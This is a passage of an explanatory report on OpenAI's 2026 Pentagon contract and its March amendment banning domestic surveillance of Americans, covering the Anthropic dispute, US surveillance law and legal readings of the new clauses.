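# OpenAI's March 2026 Pentagon contract amendment: the ban on domestic surveillance and the pause on NSA use

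## What had OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon before the amendment?

On 2 March 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced an amendment to its 27 February agreement with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The February agreement lets the department run OpenAI's models on its classified networks. The March amendment consists of two clauses that bar intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance through personal data that the government buys. In the same announcement, an update to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company reported that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a further agreement.

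### The prototype award of June 2025

The February agreement was legally a new version of an older contract. According to documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported on in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the agreement originated in a prototype deal from the previous summer.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes AI across the armed forces, made that award on 16 June 2025. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives its value as $200 million, for prototypes of "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, for warfighting and office work. The $200 million was a ceiling (OpenAI, 2025), and the Pentagon legally committed only $1,999,998 at the time, about one per cent of it.

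OpenAI and the Pentagon described the work differently. OpenAI wrote about health care for service members and their families, procurement data and cyber defence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* quotes a Pentagon official on "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, and on greater "Joint Force lethality". One contract could cover both, and OpenAI told DefenseScoop that the applications were still undecided. It said every use had to comply with its own usage policies, which then prohibited using its tools to develop or operate weapons.

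The award was an other transaction agreement, a flexible kind of contract that Congress lets the Pentagon use for research and prototypes. These agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. They can lead to a larger production deal, which OpenAI named as a possible next step. They are also harder for the public to track, because they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website. The journalist Jack Poulson found a separate agreement of this kind between OpenAI and the military's cyberwarfare command (*OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*). The procurement record, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*, shows $3.5 million for "AI platform training" over one year from October 2025, more than the Pentagon had committed to the far better known prototype.

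Reports disagree about when the prototype contract began and how long it runs. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) dates the contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to July 2025, and its companion article says OpenAI's runs for two years. The Pentagon's notice gives a start date of June 2025, with completion expected in July 2026. June is right for OpenAI, because the notice is the first-hand record and the Pentagon official told DefenseScoop a day after it came out that partnerships with other companies would follow in the coming weeks. The contract's length seems to have changed. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a record last modified on 31 March 2026, shows the end date moving from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027, which extends the contract from one year to two. The sum obligated stayed at about $2.0 million.

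### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

OpenAI's next public step was to promise a custom ChatGPT for unclassified work on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house website for AI chatbots. It announced this on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), which described the site as a platform for 3 million civilian and military staff. The site had opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, according to the Pentagon's own news service (Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). OpenAI intended its chatbot mostly for paperwork, such as summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and compiling compliance checklists.

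This was an announcement and not yet a service. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026, together with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the February post already contained a phrase that mattered a good deal. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards on the platform would support "all lawful uses". Eight months earlier it had pointed to its own usage policies as the limit on military work, and now it pointed to the law. (Three days before the post, on 6 February, OpenAI and the government had also signed a document expanding the prototype contract, though they and The Intercept disagree about what the final text contained.)

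### The break with Anthropic and the deal of 27 February

By then the Pentagon was in a dispute over the same phrase with Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract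 for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

Anthropic refused. At 3:47 on Friday afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon was already negotiating with OpenAI. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, had telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Wednesday, and they had a rough framework within a day, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, which cites the New York Times. Altman announced the finished deal late on Friday, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After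 Anthropic Dustup* (2026). The Anthropic dispute is still in the courts. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August 2026, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting under a different statute. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court for a rehearing, which Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought likely as of 20 November.

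On 28 February OpenAI published its own account of the new deal. It named three "red lines", uses of its technology that it would not allow:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- the direction of autonomous weapons systems;
- high-stakes automated decisions, with "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their conduct, as the example.

Anthropic had lost its contracts over the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it was surprising that OpenAI claimed both. But these red lines are OpenAI's statement of principle, and the contract has its own wording. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", subject to the other terms, while OpenAI keeps its own technical safeguards around them. For intelligence work, any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act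 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign-intelligence purpose. The contract also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". It also bars using the models for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws permit it.

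The phrase "mass domestic surveillance" does not appear in the contract text OpenAI published. The February agreement's limits on surveillance therefore depended largely on the laws in that list, which critics immediately began to scrutinize.

### The surveillance laws and their vocabulary

American surveillance statutes give special protection to a *U.S. person*, which mainly means a citizen or lawful permanent resident, regardless of location. A green-card holder on holiday in Spain is therefore a U.S. person, but a Spanish tourist in Florida is not.

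The *Fourth Amendment* forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a warrant from a judge first. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the warrant requirement to location records that the government seeks from mobile phone companies. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, bought databases of US smartphone locations without a warrant. In an internal memo quoted by Understanding AI, the agency took the view that *Carpenter* did not cover data sold on the open market.

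Such data is *commercially acquired information*, meaning personal records, such as location or web browsing data, that the government buys instead of collecting under a warrant or court order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said that current law neither restricts nor prohibits buying such data in bulk and having AI analyse it (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Scattered records reveal little about anyone until they are combined, which AI makes easy.

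*FISA*, passed in 1978, governs spying for foreign intelligence that involves the United States. To tap the phone of a suspected foreign agent in Chicago, the government ordinarily needs an order from a special court that meets in secret. That court has at times approved very broad requests. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about an order that gave the government the calling records of millions of Americans from Verizon and other phone companies. According to Understanding AI, the government argued that every American's phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations.

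*Section 702*, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers surveillance of foreigners abroad. At the time of the February agreement, it let the government compel American internet and phone companies to help collect those foreigners' messages. The court approved general procedures rather than a separate order for each target. If the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi who exchanges messages with a cousin in Detroit, it collects the cousin's messages too. Gathering Americans' data during surveillance aimed at someone else is called *incidental collection*. It is lawful, but agencies have to follow rules about how they keep, search and share the data.

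Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers most intelligence collection that falls outside FISA, especially collection overseas. Under the order, the NSA can tap a cable in another country to follow a foreign army without going to the FISA court, and Americans' calls on the same cable can end up in the agency's files. A president can rewrite the order without asking Congress.

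The *National Security Act of 1947* is mostly about organisation. It created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Council and brought the armed services under a single secretary. It also sets rules for oversight. For example, before the CIA secretly arms a rebel group, the president must approve the operation in a written finding and must normally inform Congress. Very little in the Act concerns what an analyst may do with an American's records, so it adds less to the contract than its name suggests.

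### The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, and Titles 10 and 50

Nine of the country's intelligence organisations belong to the Pentagon. Four are agencies in their own right, and the armed services run the rest.

| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intercepts foreign communications and other electronic signals, and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks |
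| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Studies foreign militaries for commanders and policymakers, and runs human sources of its own |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Turns satellite and aerial images into maps and analysis |
| National Reconnaissance Office | Builds and operates spy satellites |
| Intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force | Supply their own services with intelligence, for instance on the units and weapons they may face |

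The CIA is not on the list because it is outside the Pentagon. Cyber Command is also missing, as it is a military command and not an intelligence agency, but it has close ties to the NSA. Poulson points out that Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board, once headed Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

Lawyers also classify this work by which title of the US Code, the collected federal statutes, authorises it. Title 10 governs the armed forces and their operations, while Title 50 generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. According to Nolan, Cyber Command's support for military operations comes under Title 10, and the work of the NSA and CIA generally comes under Title 50. The DIA does both kinds of work.

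Legal scholars described an increasingly blurry line between Title 10 and Title 50 work. For example, a DIA analyst might study the movements of phones around a foreign port. If a commander needs the result to plan an operation, the job looks like Title 10 work. If the result goes into a report for the White House on what a foreign government intends, the job looks more like Title 50 work. The analyst might use the same data and software for both. In the days after the February agreement, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told a colleague that the contract did not cover the intelligence agencies' Title 50 work. Neither title appears in the contract text that OpenAI had published.

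## Why did OpenAI reopen the deal within three days?

OpenAI reopened the deal because the contract text it published on Saturday 28 February did not cover the practice that worried critics most, which was the government buying Americans' personal data in bulk and having AI analyse it. The evidence for this is fairly good, but it is harder to tell how much the boycott and staff anger contributed, since both grew over the same weekend.

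### From Friday night to Tuesday

On the afternoon of Friday 27 February, just after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Sam Altman told a staff meeting that a Pentagon deal was taking shape. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he said the Pentagon was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract and let the company build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical and human controls around a model. Staff also heard that surveillance of foreigners had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders.

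At 10 p.m. Altman was on the phone with Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, settling the last details, according to Frenkel, Metz and Barnes in *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 10:12 p.m. in Washington, so Altman seems to have announced the deal almost immediately after the call.

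On Saturday OpenAI published two paragraphs of the contract with its own explanation. That night Altman and several colleagues took questions on X. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said OpenAI had hurried to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and that if that worked, the company would "look like geniuses".

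On Sunday the New York Times and The Atlantic published accounts of how the Anthropic talks had collapsed. On Monday 2 March Altman told employees in an internal post that OpenAI would amend the contract, and that evening he shared the post on X. OpenAI's web page dates the update 2 March, but some copies of the post show 3 March because of time zones. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) appeared at 02:39 GMT on Tuesday, when it was still 9:39 p.m. on Monday in Washington. On Tuesday Altman faced his staff at another company meeting, and protesters gathered outside.

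### The gap in the February wording

The February agreement covered surveillance in one short paragraph. It required compliance with existing laws, and its main additional limit was a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", which applied only "as consistent with these authorities".

That wording left the Pentagon a lot of room. A ban on *unconstrained* monitoring still permits monitoring under some constraint, and the published text does not define how much constraint is enough. *Private information* arguably excludes records that anyone can buy, and the existing authorities the text refers to do not clearly forbid such purchases.

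An app on someone's phone records its location, and the records end up with a data broker, a company that collects personal data from many sources and sells it. Government agencies can buy the records too. *Carpenter* requires a warrant when the government demands location records from a phone company, but a broker sells them willingly, so the government doesn't have to compel it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) exempted its purchases from *Carpenter* in a memo that gave only its own reading of the case, and no judge had to approve the memo before the buying began. The purchases came to light in 2021, according to Understanding AI.

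Suppose a DIA analyst looking for a foreign spy's contacts buys a year of location records for every phone in Washington. The purpose is foreign intelligence, as the contract requires. The agency's lawyers could argue that the monitoring is not unconstrained, because the agency has rules for handling such data, and that records on open sale are not private. It is hard to find words in the February paragraph that would prevent the analyst from then asking an OpenAI model to list everyone who regularly visited a certain street. Axios' *Scoop* reached much the same conclusion about location data, web browsing records and financial information from brokers.

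On Saturday night, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan wrote, according to Kahn, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," but added that the contract included a binding ban on mass domestic surveillance. Asked whether the Pentagon might use OpenAI's models to analyse such data at scale, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". Understanding AI cited the DIA's purchases as evidence that she was wrong. Her two answers are compatible if she meant that the Pentagon may buy the data but not analyse it in bulk, though the published contract did not draw that distinction.

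Lawyers also disagreed about whether the contract tied its limits to the law as it stood in February 2026. OpenAI said it did, so later changes in law or policy could not loosen them. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that nothing in the published text stopped the Pentagon from changing its policies. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the Pentagon could rewrite its own policies on autonomous weapons, but that the contract did seem to hold it to current interpretations of the surveillance laws. He cautioned that nobody could judge the limits properly without the whole contract. The dispute hardly matters for purchased data, because the law in February 2026 already allowed the DIA to buy it.

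Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, raised a separate objection that new wording about data brokers would not address. He argued that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" because it accepted Executive Order 12333 and the incidental collection that comes with it.

### Bulk data in the Anthropic talks

The Sunday newspaper accounts made the gap look worse by showing that the Pentagon had just been bargaining over this same kind of data. On Friday afternoon, according to Frenkel and colleagues, Michael told Anthropic's executives that the Pentagon wanted to be able to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic was prepared to let the NSA use Claude on classified material the agency had collected under FISA, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude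 on unclassified commercial data. The two sides still disagreed over a few words when the deadline passed.

Understanding AI summarises a similar account from The Atlantic. The Pentagon first offered to renounce mass surveillance with qualifiers such as "as appropriate", then agreed to drop them. But it still wanted to use Anthropic's AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, including credit card transactions and Google searches.

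Michael gave a different account, writing on Sunday evening that Anthropic's wording would have stopped Pentagon employees from doing a LinkedIn search or using public databases to recruit people. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* reported that he later complained on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people". He may be right that Anthropic's draft was too broad, but his complaint also confirms the newspapers' main point, that the talks stalled over the bulk collection of data the government could get without a warrant.

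The February agreement that OpenAI signed did not mention commercial data. This was damaging because OpenAI's leaders had presented the agreement as stronger than any earlier contract for classified work, including Anthropic's, and Anthropic had refused to sign without a promise on commercial data.

### Pressure from staff and users

Some of the staff pressure began before OpenAI signed the deal. Employees of Google and OpenAI had already published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse Pentagon demands for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, so only dozens were from OpenAI at that point. The total later reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

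After the contract text came out, a few employees criticised it under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on keeping advanced models in line with human intentions, called the added restrictions "window dressing" on an agreement to allow all lawful purposes. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on Monday morning that he did not think the deal "was worth it". Another employee told CNN anonymously that many colleagues respected Anthropic for refusing and thought OpenAI had rushed a contract of this size. But Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that many employees also accepted that the government needs support in its competition with China. Much of the anger, then, was about how Altman had handled the deal rather than about military work itself.

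Users reacted quickly too. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published figures from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 per cent on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous month. One-star reviews rose 775 per cent the same day. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart, and on Monday it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

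Lee does not give the number of uninstalls behind these percentages, so it is easy to read too much into them. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's. Its daily US users were down only 2 per cent on the previous week, and its worldwide daily users rose 3 per cent on the Monday. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT was spreading on social media and that Reddit posts about leaving ChatGPT drew tens of thousands of upvotes. By the time Altman announced the amendment, OpenAI had a serious reputation problem but had lost only a small part of its audience.

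Chalk messages, including "Show the contract", also began to appear on the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Saturday evening, according to Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties*.

### How Altman got the change, and why

Altman approached Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios. Its sources said on Monday that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it.

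During Saturday's question session, Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, said that people at Anthropic seemed to have "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff". Mulligan argued that layered technical safeguards protected people better than usage policies did. By Monday, OpenAI had shifted its position and gone back to the Pentagon for better contract wording.

In his internal post, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the situation, but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". It looked opportunistic largely because he had written to staff on Thursday evening that OpenAI, like Anthropic, opposed AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. He had already been discussing a deal of his own with Michael since Wednesday. Axios obtained the memo to staff for *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's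 red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026).

Accounts differ on who started those discussions. Understanding AI reports that Michael called Altman, while The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that Altman contacted Michael. Both rely on the New York Times, where Frenkel and colleagues wrote only that Altman "got on a call with Michael", without specifying who initiated it.

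The best evidence for why OpenAI reopened the deal comes from its own staff. Altman wrote on X that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make its position especially clear, including on commercially acquired information. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original wording had left too many questions open about new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible, and that the update addressed them. The amendment supports both accounts, since it names the data that critics had found missing from the original.

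There is some evidence that staff pressure also mattered. Altman told employees about the change before he told the public, and Kahn thought that part of the weekend's social media effort was aimed at calming them. Little evidence besides the timing links the change to the loss of users. The Decoder suggests that cancelled accounts helped get OpenAI's attention, and that leaks about the negotiations probably explain how quickly it changed course. Both ideas are plausible, but the outlet cites nobody at OpenAI for either. Tuesday's protest came too late to have caused the change.

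The Pentagon, by contrast, saw the dispute as being about whether a private company could dictate terms to the military. An official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The official said the Pentagon would always come to the table for a reasonable discussion, but that Anthropic had "personal vendettas". According to Pirate Wires, Michael also called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and weapons "red herrings".

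This would explain why the Pentagon gave OpenAI wording on commercial data so soon after refusing Anthropic a promise on the same subject. Personal dislike probably contributed, since Michael had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar. But the official's account is hard to reconcile with the Friday call, in which Michael reportedly asked for permission to collect and analyse Americans' commercial data. Another possibility is that OpenAI's wording restricted the Pentagon less than the promise Anthropic had wanted.

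### The reaction after 2 March

The amendment won over some critics. Bullock called it "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance" but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Brown backed the new terms but argued that people should not have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies. He wanted democratic institutions to close the remaining gaps before those agencies got access.

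Others wanted an independent review of the new language, and Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, asked for outside lawyers to analyse it. She then reposted legal opinions on both sides, including one that called the amendment's wording "weasel language". At Tuesday's staff meeting Altman repeated that rushing the deal had been a "mistake", but also said that OpenAI could not weigh in on individual military uses of its technology, according to Gold.

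That evening about three dozen protesters, by Platformer's estimate, picketed the headquarters over grievances ranging from surveillance to data centres and billionaires. One protester, Niki Dupuis, told Local News Matters (2026) that nothing in the deal so far gave confidence that OpenAI's red lines were as strict as Anthropic's. A photograph in News Central TV's *OpenAI Robotics Chief Quits Over Pentagon Deal* shows signs with pictures of robot dogs that protesters planted on the National Mall in Washington later that week, apparently on Friday 6 March.

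Amodei was harsher, writing in a leaked memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". On Thursday 5 March he apologised for the tone and said he had written the memo six days earlier. That was about 27 February, so he was judging the original deal rather than the amendment. Platformer also noted reports that OpenAI was already back in talks with the Pentagon about further safeguards.

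Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over the deal despite the amendment, Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported on 8 March. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI said she had run hardware and operations within the robotics division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), though headlines called her the company's robotics chief.

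After she left, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the agreement and described the company's red lines as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", according to The American Bazaar (2026). In February, the first red line had covered only *mass* domestic surveillance.

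## What do the new surveillance clauses forbid?

The new clauses forbid the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models for deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with data the Pentagon bought lawfully. An analyst who used a model to track a named American's phone with purchased location records would violate the clauses on almost any reading. The clauses are much less clear about whether an analyst may process a huge purchased dataset that happens to include Americans, or ask a single question about who visited a certain building. Those cases depend on a few words that the published text doesn't define.

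### The new text beside the February paragraph

One clause provides that OpenAI's models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of "U.S. persons and nationals". It begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA as examples. The other clause clarifies that the department understands this ban to "prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

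OpenAI describes the clauses as additional language, so the February paragraph apparently stays in the contract alongside them.

| | February paragraph | March clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Opens with "For intelligence activities" | Any use of the AI system |
| Forbidden conduct | "Unconstrained monitoring" | "Domestic surveillance", which includes tracking and monitoring |
| State of mind | Not mentioned | "Intentionally", "deliberate" |
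| Data | "Private information" | Purchased "personal or identifiable information" expressly included |
| People protected | "U.S. persons" | "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Authorities named | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333, Pentagon directives | Fourth Amendment, National Security Act, FISA |

The mention of purchased data is the biggest addition. In February the Pentagon could argue that records sold openly were not "private information". The clarification rules out that argument because it specifically mentions commercially acquired information and covers both buying and using it.

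The new ban also omits the word "unconstrained". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked what that word meant and who would decide. An agency's own rules might have counted as a constraint in February, but following them would not exempt surveillance from the March ban. The ban also covers all "domestic surveillance", even on a small scale, while OpenAI's original red line covered only the "mass" kind.

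The March ban is narrower in one respect than the February ban on unconstrained monitoring, because it has an intent requirement and the earlier ban did not. This does not weaken Americans' protections as long as both bans stand, since the Pentagon must comply with each. But OpenAI leaves out the word "intentionally" in its summary of the amendment, which says that its tools will not conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons.

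The new list omits Executive Order 12333, but this probably matters less than it seems to, because the list begins with "including", which makes it open-ended, and the February paragraph still names the order.

Charlie Bullock called the text a significant improvement, but in the same post he repeated that nobody could be sure without seeing the whole contract. He was also puzzled that the Pentagon had accepted wording so close to what it had just punished Anthropic for requesting. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, on the blog thezvi, reprinted his post with other lawyers' reactions.

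Brad Carson, who was general counsel and then under secretary of the Army in the Obama administration, also saw an improvement, provided the Pentagon applies the text in good faith. Intelligence agencies may lawfully analyse commercial databases about Americans, he wrote, so a ban on doing that goes further than current law. He then imagined himself as an "evil" Pentagon general counsel and explained how he would get round each phrase. Carson has a stake in the wider dispute because, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, he co-founded Public First, a political action committee that supports AI safety regulation and takes some of its money from Anthropic. Still, anyone can check his arguments against the published text.

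### Two precedents from FISA

Arguing over single words can look pedantic, but two of the best-known surveillance programmes under FISA each depended on one.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which amended FISA in 2001, was the basis for the phone-records order that Snowden leaked. It let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The government persuaded the FISA court, in secret, that this covered nearly everyone's phone records, and not just those of a suspect and perhaps the people the suspect called, as most people would assume. It argued that investigators needed to search the whole set to find the few records that mattered. Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026), written in a personal capacity,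 that the collection went on for a decade. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected the government's reading and Congress ended the programme.

Section 702 is closer to OpenAI's contract because both rely on the word "intentionally." It barred the government from intentionally targeting Americans or anyone in the United States. Agencies complied by targeting foreigners abroad, but they could then search for a particular American in the messages they had collected incidentally.

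Once the NSA has the messages of the engineer in Karachi, an analyst can look up the cousin in Detroit by name, intending to read what the cousin wrote. According to Laperruque, the government's position is that only the original targeting and collection count as surveillance, and that the later search does not, even when it is deliberate.

These precedents do not prove that the Pentagon would treat OpenAI's contract the same way. OpenAI is a party to the contract and can object to a strained reading, while Americans whose phone records the NSA held could not object to a court ruling they knew nothing about. Still, the precedents are a reason to check how a determined lawyer could interpret the wording. Brian McGrail, senior counsel at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called the amendment a step in the right direction but warned that national security agencies keep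 "interpreting exceptions in an extremely broad fashion" (San Antonio Observer, *OpenAI Quietly Rewrites Pentagon Deal After Surveillance Concern*, 2026).

### "Consistent with applicable laws"

The opening words of the ban could mean two things. They might reinforce the ban, so that the Pentagon, in keeping with laws that protect Americans, will not use the models to spy on them. Or they might limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids, in which case it would add almost nothing to "all lawful purposes".

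Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, leans towards the limiting interpretation. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she concedes that the phrase is unclear on its face. But she points to the rest of the published text, which defines OpenAI's guardrails by reference to laws and Pentagon policies and so leaves the government to interpret them. Anthropic, by contrast, had reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself.

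EFF reaches a similar conclusion from history, arguing that the government has never taken obeying the law to mean that it can't conduct domestic surveillance. Officials defended the programmes Snowden exposed, saying they were lawful from the start. Laperruque adds that some of the legal reasoning behind such programmes was secret and poor. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote memos approving dragnet surveillance of Americans. The department later revoked them as unsound, but until then officials treated them as the law.

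The best argument that the ban goes beyond existing law comes from the clarifying clause. It mentions purchased data, which the Pentagon could already legally buy and analyse. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, that mention would have no effect, and courts generally avoid reading a contract in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. Legal experts interviewed for The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026) thought the update at least implied limits beyond existing law. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that citing particular statutes does not change the agreed prohibition.

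This seems the stronger argument for purchased data. It is weaker for data the clauses do not mention, such as messages the government intercepted under Section 702. A Pentagon lawyer could more easily argue that the law allows searches of such data and that the opening words preserve that permission.

The phrase also raises the question of which laws apply. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) had already disputed OpenAI's claim that the February text locked in the law as it then stood. After the amendment, co-author Jeremy Howard posted an informal opinion from the head of a law firm, who called "applicable laws" a moving target. The new clauses do not say that they refer to the law as of March 2026. They cite FISA by its year of passage, 1978, but Congress has amended the act many times since. An important part of it, Section 702, was also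 up for renewal seven weeks after the amendment, because Congress had set it to expire on 20 April 2026 (govinfo, *Title 50—War and National Defense*).

Adding a sentence to the contract saying that the ban applies even if the law would otherwise permit the surveillance could settle most of this.

### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

Critics objected most often to these two words. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveat about intent was "the get out of jail free card right there". Agencies have for years described collecting Americans' data as incidental, which EFF explains as meaning "not intentionally". Laperruque says the same reasoning applies when an agency buys a worldwide dataset under Executive Order 12333, because the agency is not targeting Americans, though it assumes that the data will include some.

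The Intercept also recalls a Senate exchange from March 2013, when Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper, under oath, answered no, then added "Not wittingly". A few months later, Snowden's documents showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

The law-firm head whom Howard quoted listed four states of mind that lawyers distinguish, from the hardest to prove to the easiest: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. People act purposely when they want a result and knowingly when they are practically certain of it. They are reckless if they ignore a serious risk, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but did not. Courts often place "intentionally" between purposely and knowingly. So if an analyst feeds a model a file labelled "foreign phones" without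 opening it, and half the phones turn out to be in Texas, the analyst has been reckless but has probably not broken the ban.

Some requirement of intent is hard to avoid, however, because Pentagon files contain information about many Americans, including the Pentagon's own staff. Without such a requirement, using a model to summarise a stray email might breach the contract. The word "intentionally" also applies to how the Pentagon *uses* the model, whereas the doctrine of incidental collection concerns how the government *obtains* data. An analyst who asks a model what a named American did last week is using it intentionally, even if the government obtained the records by accident. On that reading, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Section 702, which let agencies deliberately search for messages they were not allowed to target for collection.

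In the remaining cases, nobody asks about Americans, but the model's output includes information about them anyway. Tillipman suggests that the contract either define domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the Pentagon can foresee, or set procedures for handling such results. Without one of these changes, she writes, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

### "The Department understands"

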